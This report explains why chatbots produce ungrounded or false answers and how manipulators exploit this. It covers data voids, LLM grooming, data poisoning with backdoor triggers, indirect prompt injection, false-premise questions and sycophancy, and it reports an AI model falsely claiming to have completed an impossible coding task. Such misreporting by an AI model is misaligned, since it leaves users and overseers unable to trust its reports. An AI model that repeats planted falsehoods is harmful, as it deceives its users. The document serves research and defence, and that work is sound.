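# Manipulation and misinformation risks from ungrounded language model outputs

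## How chatbots produce answers and what grounding means

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people converse with a language model, and many people now ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Their answers are fluent and confident whether or not they are true, because nothing in the basic process makes the model check a statement against a reliable source before producing it. This leads to ordinary errors. It can also help people who want to spread a particular falsehood, such as state propagandists or sellers of sham supplements, because a chatbot may repeat their claim to a user who doesn't know where it came from.

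### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build these systems in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes pre-training as the stage in which a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of material, much of it from the internet. A language model tries to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make better predictions more likely. This takes weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information about the world, but only as a by-product of learning which words tend to follow which.

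A sentence can be probable without being true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example of a model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may assign a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat" because the sentence fits the pattern, even though the training text contained nothing false. Real training text is less reliable, because it includes novels and jokes as well as the errors and deliberate deceptions that people post online.

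A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The base model first learns to imitate a small set of ideal answers. People then compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers now also reward answers whose correctness they can verify, chiefly in mathematics and code. Such checks are rarely available for claims about last week's news or the safety of a supplement.

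The public uses products built around models. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that adds a chat window, filters and web access to a model such as GPT-5. The operator, whoever runs the chatbot, also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes to the model with every conversation and that users usually do not see. The operator and the model's developer may be different companies, as when a shop runs its customer service bot on another company's model.

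### What retrieval adds

A model's knowledge goes out of date after training. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web or a database and reads the results before it answers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns pages, the system ranks them and selects some, perhaps over several rounds, and the model writes an answer that draws on the selected text. A page can end up cited (its content appears with a link), used (its content appears without a link), listed (the link appears without the content) or absent. A reader who wants to check an answer has no link to the used pages, and the listed pages look like sources even though they contributed nothing visible.

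The model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the text of the retrieved pages as one input. NIST identifies this as a root cause of many security weaknesses, because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel.

Retrieval can make answers more factual and easier to trace, but it guarantees neither. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) cautions that "retrieval is not automatically grounding" because the documents may be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or hostile, and adding more of them can dilute the model's attention to the relevant ones.

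### Accurate and grounded

An answer is accurate if it is true, and grounded if an identifiable source that the model used or cites supports its claims. A case from January 2025 shows why the two should not be confused, as they often are. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media circulated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in the strike. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who works at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that Denmark's military command denied having any such instructor. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact anyway.

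Suppose a user asks whether a Danish instructor died at Kryvyi Rih. Four kinds of answer are possible:

| | A source supports the answer | No source supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "No", with a link to the Danish military's denial | "No", with no source or with a link to an unrelated page |
| **False** | "Yes, Jepp Hansen", with a link to a propaganda site that carries the story | "Yes, and two colleagues died with him", a detail found on no page |

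The user cannot tell the true but unsourced answer from a lucky guess. Retrieval helps with the invented colleagues, because checking the answer against the retrieved pages would turn up no support for them. The answer that names Hansen and links to the propaganda site would pass the same check, because the model reported its source faithfully, as retrieval systems are designed to do. But the source is wrong, and retrieval brought its false claim into the answer. Sadeghi shows a real case in which the chatbot of the French company Mistral cited a propaganda article for the false claim that a Ukrainian interpreter had fled to Bulgaria.

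A model that treats every retrieved page as authoritative copies the page's errors, but telling it to distrust what it retrieves makes it fall back on its training, which may be older or wrong. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between being factual and being faithful to the retrieved text. It proposes a method that weighs the user's request, the retrieved text and the model's stored information against one another, which improved results across several models. For an invented pilot, though, the training data may contain nothing to weigh against the retrieved text.

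Researchers can measure the two properties separately. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, sorts the factual claims in an answer into supported, unsupported, contradicted and unverifiable. It counts an answer as fully grounded only when the evidence supports every claim that can be checked. An answer may meet that standard and still leave out half of what the user asked for. The study also found that its own system's advantage in grounding came partly from brevity, because shorter answers contained fewer unsupported side remarks. A high groundedness score may therefore partly reflect how little a system says. The main evidence on public chatbots comes from audits, in which researchers ask the products a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. The rates they report vary widely.

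### Kinds of falsehood and how they get in

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces without anyone having planted it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute the error to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt, even if it is true. "Hallucination rates" from two studies may therefore measure different things.

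*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation broadly, as false or misleading content regardless of the intention behind it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. The Hansen story was disinformation when Russian state media published it. A chatbot that repeats the story to a user delivers misinformation, with no intention of its own. The chatbot is not hallucinating, though the result may look the same to the user. The remedy also differs, because better-calibrated guessing would not help against a story that the model found in print.

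Stories like this work best in a data void, a topic or search phrase on which little or no reliable material exists online. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described search engine queries for which the available data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Before January 2025, the name Jepp Hansen led to little beyond an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so the false story had almost no competition. A manipulator can also create a void by inventing a term. Guerra and colleagues imagine a fraudster who makes up a supplement called "Ulvexa", a word found nowhere on the web, and then publishes the only pages that mention it. A parent looking at an ordinary results page might notice the odd blogs and the lack of any reputable site, but a chatbot's summary removes those warning signs.

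Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change its output. NIST distinguishes poisoning that alters responses to particular queries from poisoning that installs a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers the unwanted behaviour whenever it appears. LLM grooming is a looser and more public tactic of flooding the web with propaganda in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will train on it or retrieve it. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term and applied it to the Pravda network, a set of automated pro-Russian sites that by the group's estimate produce at least three million articles a year. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the network's purpose is almost certainly to shape what certain models answer. That purpose does not establish that the tactic works, and Guerra and colleagues point to research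 that links the appearance of Kremlin-aligned sites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than to the volume of propaganda.

### Four places to steer an answer

Someone who wants to push an answer in a chosen direction can work through the user's question, the system prompt, the pages the chatbot retrieves or the data the model trained on. (Changing the weights directly is also possible, but it takes access that most outsiders lack, unless the developer has published the weights or offers customers a way to retrain the model.)

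A false-premise question takes a false claim for granted, as in "How did the Danish instructor at Kryvyi Rih die?" A user may ask one deliberately to get a quotable passage, which then harms whoever reads it later. Sadeghi notes that Chinese and Russian state media have already cited chatbot responses to lend weight to unsubstantiated stories. But users do not always choose the words they type. In the Ulvexa scenario, the fraudster joins a parents' forum, praises the supplement and urges the others to look it up for themselves. A parent who does so feels like an independent investigator, but is the victim of a fraudster who never touched the chatbot.

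The operator controls the system prompt, which can harm the operator's own users, who cannot see it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how much latitude OpenAI allows operators. OpenAI's models should rank instructions by the authority of whoever issued them, and truthfulness is a default that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI also pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. That pledge does not cover other companies running chatbots on the same model, although OpenAI has separate usage policies for its business customers.

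An outsider who wants to control what the model retrieves needs only a website that the search step will find, and any user whose question leads there can be harmed. Security researchers have concentrated on pages that contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes OpenAI's 2024 rules, which require models to treat instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information rather than orders. This is a sensible defence against hidden commands, but it does nothing about a page asserting that Ulvexa is safe for children, because the page contains no command to disregard and the model already treats it as information.

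Training data is an attacker's slowest route and potentially the one with the widest reach. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text. That is far more than any staff could read, and developers collect it from sources that outsiders can write to. An attacker cannot be sure that a given text will get through the developer's filters, but if it does, it may affect every product built on the model and may be very difficult to find afterwards.

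### Where the concern came from

Concern about fluent text with no meaning behind it predates chatbots that search the web. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. This sense of "grounded" is broader than being supported by a source. Readers supply the missing meaning because they are used to language that someone meant and will take responsibility for. They used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches word patterns together by probability, without reference to meaning.

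"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that language models stitch text together haphazardly without reference to meaning, and warned that readers would trust the result too much. It cited earlier research showing that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which would let extremists easily fill a message board with apparent sympathisers. It also cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The claim about meaning has since become harder to defend. By 2025 systems built on language models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, which is hard to explain if they only stitch text together haphazardly. The warning about readers doesn't depend on that claim, since people can trust a false sentence too much however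 the machine produced it.

Later in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published a taxonomy of 21 risks in six areas. It became one of the most cited in the field, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of such lists, used it as a starting framework. Weidinger and colleagues left out any danger that depends on superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later drew a similar line between unreliable AI and superintelligent AI. Weidinger and colleagues also warned that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

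Their taxonomy separated misinformation, which they took to arise without ill intent on the user's part, from malicious uses, in which users or product developers set out to cause harm. The fraudster behind Ulvexa, who was neither the chatbot's user nor its developer, fits neither category well. Later lists give more attention to attacks by outsiders. OWASP, a community body for web security, includes prompt injection and data poisoning alongside misinformation in its ten main risks for language model applications (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*). Wei and colleagues surveyed research up to June 2026 and found that studies of models as tools for producing or detecting falsehoods had multiplied since 2023. Studies of models as targets of attack were still comparatively few, though their number had begun to rise.

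## Theories of why models assert what they cannot verify

Chatbots can state falsehoods that nobody planted, and the reasons they do so are relevant to how easily someone could deliberately cause them to state one. The most developed explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI when they released it in September 2025. They revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a model would make errors after pre-training even if all its training text were true, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

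### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model that would do badly at judging must also do badly at writing. This is useful because judging validity is a kind of classification, and statisticians already know a good deal about why classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) fail.

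The proof starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training distribution, from which the model's training text comes, gives no probability to errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to E. The judging task is a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. To turn a language model into a classifier for this test, label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. Then, for any model,

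error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability of texts above the threshold under the model and under the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from considering each side of the threshold separately. The model generates each error above the threshold with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces such errors at least twice as often as the classifier misclassifies them. Below the threshold, the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts. The model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution does, with a discrepancy of δ. Each valid text among them has probability at most 1/|E|, so together the valid texts have at most |V|/|E|, and errors must account for the rest.

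Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Because no date exceeds the threshold, δ is zero. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The model errs 364 times in 365, or 99.7 per cent of the time.

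The argument depends heavily on δ being small. Pre-training tends to keep it small, because a model that gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities by one factor. Kalai and colleagues compare a model with a small δ to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. A system with a large δ can escape the bound. For example, one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is useless for predicting ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

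### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, while one person's birthday tells it nothing about another's. For facts of this kind the theory gives a more specific bound. Call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and let s be the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Let w be the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

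error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The assumptions are strict. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that answer can be written in only one way. Each training example pairs a question with either the right answer or "I don't know", and the mix of questions is the same as the mix users will later ask. Kalai and colleagues call that last condition unrealistic, though they expect even higher error rates where it fails.

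"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This summary omits the bound's correction terms, which are not always small. In the birthday example, with the miscalibration term δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 19 per cent for a billion. The paper also shows that some calibrated algorithm can keep its error close to the share of facts that appear once, so the bound cannot be raised by much.

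Invented references are hard to explain by singletons alone. People mention a published work in many places, so few references should be singletons, appearing only once in the training data, yet made-up citations have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a separate cause, that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They may well be right, but that would mean a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

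### Other proofs that some error is unavoidable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that no model of any design can be free of hallucination. One of their proofs numbers all models and all inputs, then defines the correct answer to input 5 as something other than what model 5 outputs, and so on for every number. Each model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, to show that any model must answer wrongly for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, a table of corrections would be enough to solve the problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

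A third argument is that a model that fits in a given number of bits cannot store an arbitrary set of facts that needs more bits.

Neither the listing argument nor the halting argument shows that a model has to assert something false when it could decline to answer. The listing argument counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it differs from the stipulated truth, and the halting argument allows only yes or no. The printed proof that every model errs on infinitely many inputs also contains a slip. It assigns to input k the model numbered k mod (k+1), which is always k, so it shows each model erring on only one input. Assigning each model to infinitely many inputs would repair the proof. The size argument and the singleton bound matter most for misinformation, because both suggest that models are weakest on rare, arbitrary facts.

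### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not taught models to abstain, though in principle it could, because of how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average, while abstaining scores 0. However uncertain the model is, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its grading guide could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

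The effect appears in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 20.6 per cent right, but it got 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't trace how any benchmark changed any particular model. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Other parts of post-training may also contribute, and changing the benchmarks might not undo their effects. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four families of open models through their published training stages and measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, meaning the average probability given to the chosen option minus the share of right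 answers. Overconfidence rose by 9 percentage points between the stage that trains models to imitate good answers and the stage that trains them on preferences between answers, while accuracy hardly changed.

### Scoring that penalises errors

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), and the 30 per cent guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average.

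| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score, 30% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Penalties for guessing are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that it should apply to the main benchmarks rather than to special hallucination tests that few people look at. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer watching accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers,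 it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard would have scored higher by never answering.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, and it credits Kalai and colleagues for the reasoning. It put 6,000 expert-level questions to 36 models without web access and told them to answer only if confident. Each model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

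Scores have since risen steeply. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting had the top net score, 67, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder revision of the benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the original version on accuracy, at 53 per cent, with a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. The lowest rate on the revised version is 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Evidently developers can train a model to abstain, though nobody has shown that the new scoring prompted them to.

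A model with a high net score may still guess. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12 per cent wrongly. So when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that declines nearly every question would have one. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate.

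According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on these questions and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination. These weights are enough to discourage wild guesses on this test. For a model that gets 40 per cent right, 30 per cent wrong and abstains on the rest, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises the index only if the answer has about a 59 per cent chance of being right. But the index also includes several tests marked simply as pass or fail, among them a 1,000-question exam on which abstaining scores zero. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

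Moon mainly objects that a model may abstain more without following the stated rule. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether the models gave that answer.

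The test on four frontier models suggests that larger models do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when no threshold is stated, Gemma 27B, a mid-sized model, tends to abstain once its confidence falls below about 39 per cent. It abstains more often as a stated threshold rises. Moon also tried having an outside program make the decision, releasing an answer only if the model's corrected confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when Moon set the correction on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, at t = 0.75, the program did worse than always abstaining. This is a serious weakness for a chatbot, because users ask about many subjects.

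Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that the scheme treats every error as equally bad, even though a wrong load limit for a lift can do far more harm than a wrong acronym.

### Reasoning with and without a checker

Mohsin and colleagues argued in 2025 that next-word training favours completing patterns over drawing inferences, and that reasoning therefore breaks down on unfamiliar problems. Yet by late 2026 models were proving major theorems in formal languages that let a computer check each step.

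However, that success is due in large part to the checker. A model can make thousands of false starts on a proof because the program rejects every invalid step. No comparable program can reliably check whether a sentence about yesterday's news is true. A web search returns more text, which may be wrong. If the search finds nothing, grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

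Longer reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer from what it already has. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning cannot derive a fact like a stranger's birthday, and the available results on factual recall are consistent with this. Moving Claude Fable 5.2 from high to maximum effort raised its accuracy on the Artificial Analysis questions from 77 to 79 per cent and its net score from 64 to 67. For GPT-5.5, an earlier Artificial Analysis snapshot shows 56 per cent at high effort and 57 at extra-high. These comparisons start from a high setting and exclude web search, so they do not measure how much reasoning helps compared with no reasoning, or how much it helps a model compare sources.

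Reasoning does not reliably lead a model to abstain, either. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 85.5 per cent at high effort. It also cites a finding by the safety lab Apollo Research that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for its predecessor. Code is among the easiest model outputs to check, but a model's statement about its code is only as reliable as its other statements until someone runs the check.

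### From honest error to planted falsehood

This theory concerns unintentional error. It assumes that the training data contains no false text and that the errors in its test are random. A manipulator breaks both assumptions by choosing a falsehood and putting it where a model will read it. Applying the theory to manipulation therefore requires a further premise, that if a model cannot tell a particular falsehood from a fact, someone can supply that falsehood and the model will assert it.

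A model's ignorance alone is of little use to a manipulator. A model that guesses a birthday can pick any of 364 wrong dates, so it will seldom give the one a manipulator wants. When Kalai repeatedly asked for his own birthday, he got a different date each time. A propagandist needs the same false answer every time, and could get it by supplying text for training. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents repeat it, and repetition could have the same effect for a false date. A false date copied across a thousand pages would no longer be a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data. The singleton formula would then predict fewer errors, because it assumes that all the training text is true.

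The closest support from the theorists is a short passage in which Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate factual errors in their training text. They cite studies that found this but don't treat it formally. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Models can train on many published refutations of such famous falsehoods, but there were none for the story of the invented Danish instructor at Kryvyi Rih on the day it appeared.

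The premise is weakest for well-documented facts. Pages that name the wrong capital of France are vastly outnumbered by pages that name Paris, so a model has ample evidence to tell which is right. The premise can therefore hold only where reliable text is scarce, a situation known as a data void. The false text must also get through a developer's filters or rank high enough in search results to reach the model, unless the user's question already contains the falsehood.

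A model that abstains when unsure can still repeat planted falsehoods, because planted text can raise its estimate that they are true. Suppose a model would give a story a 30 per cent chance of being true and, at t = 0.75, would abstain. It then retrieves three planted pages that agree with one another, and its estimate rises to 90 per cent. The expected score for repeating the story is now 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so a model that follows the rule perfectly will repeat it. The story is false, and the real score is −3. Asking twice would not help, because both answers would draw on the same pages. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that consistent errors can escape methods that look for disagreement between answers. The theory does not predict how far a few planted pages move a model's estimate, which only experiments can measure.

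## Experiments with false premises and hostile instructions

Researchers have tested how much a false statement, or an instruction to make one, changes a model's answer. They have put the falsehood in a user's question, a document the user supplies, and the operator's system prompt.

False answers in these experiments arise in two ways. A model is deceived when it treats a false claim in its input as evidence and changes its answer as a result. A model complies when it produces a falsehood because someone requested it, even though it gives the correct fact when asked neutrally. ("Deceived" is shorthand and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.) A deceived model needs to weigh its sources better, while a compliant one needs to refuse or correct the request. The two failures look alike in the output, so researchers try to distinguish them by changing one condition and checking whether the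 answer changes.

### False medical claims in clinical and social-media language

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave 20 models medical texts that contained a false claim and asked each model to identify incorrect or fabricated information. Because the instruction was to find errors, compliance is unlikely to explain a miss. For one set of texts, two physicians inserted a single invented recommendation into each of a number of real hospital discharge notes. A second set consisted of 140 false claims that physicians had picked from public forums, and a third of simulated cases. The team presented each text plainly and then with ten kinds of faulty argument in several wordings. These variations account for much of the total of more than 3.4 million runs given in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*,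 a report on the study.

In Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of the plain presentations. The rate was 46.1 per cent for discharge notes and 8.9 per cent for social-media text. Rates varied even more between models than between formats. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, accepted more than 60 per cent. Models trained for medicine were not reliably safer, and one of them, MediPhi, had a rate of zero only because it declined to answer almost everything.

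Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, told HealthExec that a claim's wording matters more to these models than its correctness (*Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*). The gap between 46 and 9 per cent doesn't establish that, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum posts repeated common rumours, which the models may have seen refuted in training, whereas physicians had made up the advice in the discharge notes, such as cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. The runs that kept the claim and changed only the argument around it are better evidence. The models accepted the claim more often when it was attributed to a senior clinician. Adding that many people believed it cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight.

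The models named in these reports, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates do not indicate how chatbots perform in late 2026.

### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

A false-premise question is harder in one respect, because it contains no cue to look for an error. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions at five strengths, from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. In December 2025 they tested six models on these questions, with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. With reasoning on, the models failed to dispute 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims on average, and 37 to 70 per cent at the strongest wording. Noncommittal answers counted as failures.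 About four-fifths of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive ones, so the false ones may be harder to spot than everyday misconceptions.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. For some models, part of the gain on false claims seems to come from disputing more claims in general, including true ones. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B, a small Chinese model, disputed 67 per cent of false claims, up from 55 per cent, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77 to 70 per cent.

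The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models supported a false claim, together with the reasoning that came before. The reasoning included doubts in 57 per cent of these cases. In 43 per cent it left out contrary evidence, picked only favourable facts or misrepresented them, and in about 12 per cent it invented evidence, almost always where the user had demanded a written piece. A model that expresses doubt and then omits the contrary evidence looks compliant rather than deceived, so the study's average failure rate probably includes both kinds of failure.

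Asking a model directly whether a question has a false premise does not help much in detecting one, at least with small models. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on five open models with 1,000 real Reddit questions, half of which contained a false premise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two halves, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43.

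Larger models vary widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares models, published Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real professional terms but make no sense. Across 88 configurations of more than 80 models, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37, down from 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Extended reasoning made several model families worse at detecting the nonsense. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer.

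A model may catch nonsense but miss a plausible falsehood. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model from April 2026, reports that the model rejected 80 per cent of false premises in a test that Anthropic had made harder than earlier versions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76 per cent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 57 per cent.

### When the user insists

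Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence warrants. Someone who has picked up a false story elsewhere may press a chatbot on it, and if the chatbot gives way, it appears to confirm the story. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers after a simple expression of doubt, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges with no content make models drop correct answers but not fix wrong ones. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models gave way more often when the user expressed an opinion over several rounds than when the user expressed it once.

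Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model that gives way to a false claim is closer to being deceived than to complying. The usual explanation is that models learn to please because they are trained on ratings from people, who rate agreeable answers highly. The researchers gave two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option and varied who made it. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

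In some runs, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. A model that was merely flattering the user should then have stuck to the right answer more often, but the user's false claim had about the same effect as before. This is good evidence against flattery, but not conclusive. The researchers told the models in both conditions that only correctness counted, which may have suppressed flattery throughout. The models could also have learned a habit of agreeing during training that persists even when there is no user to please.

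Models were especially likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool they had called themselves. The finding most useful to a manipulator is that a user who merely said the tool had given that answer influenced most models nearly as much. Claiming that a credible source exists may therefore be enough, which fits the effect of the senior clinician in the Mount Sinai study.

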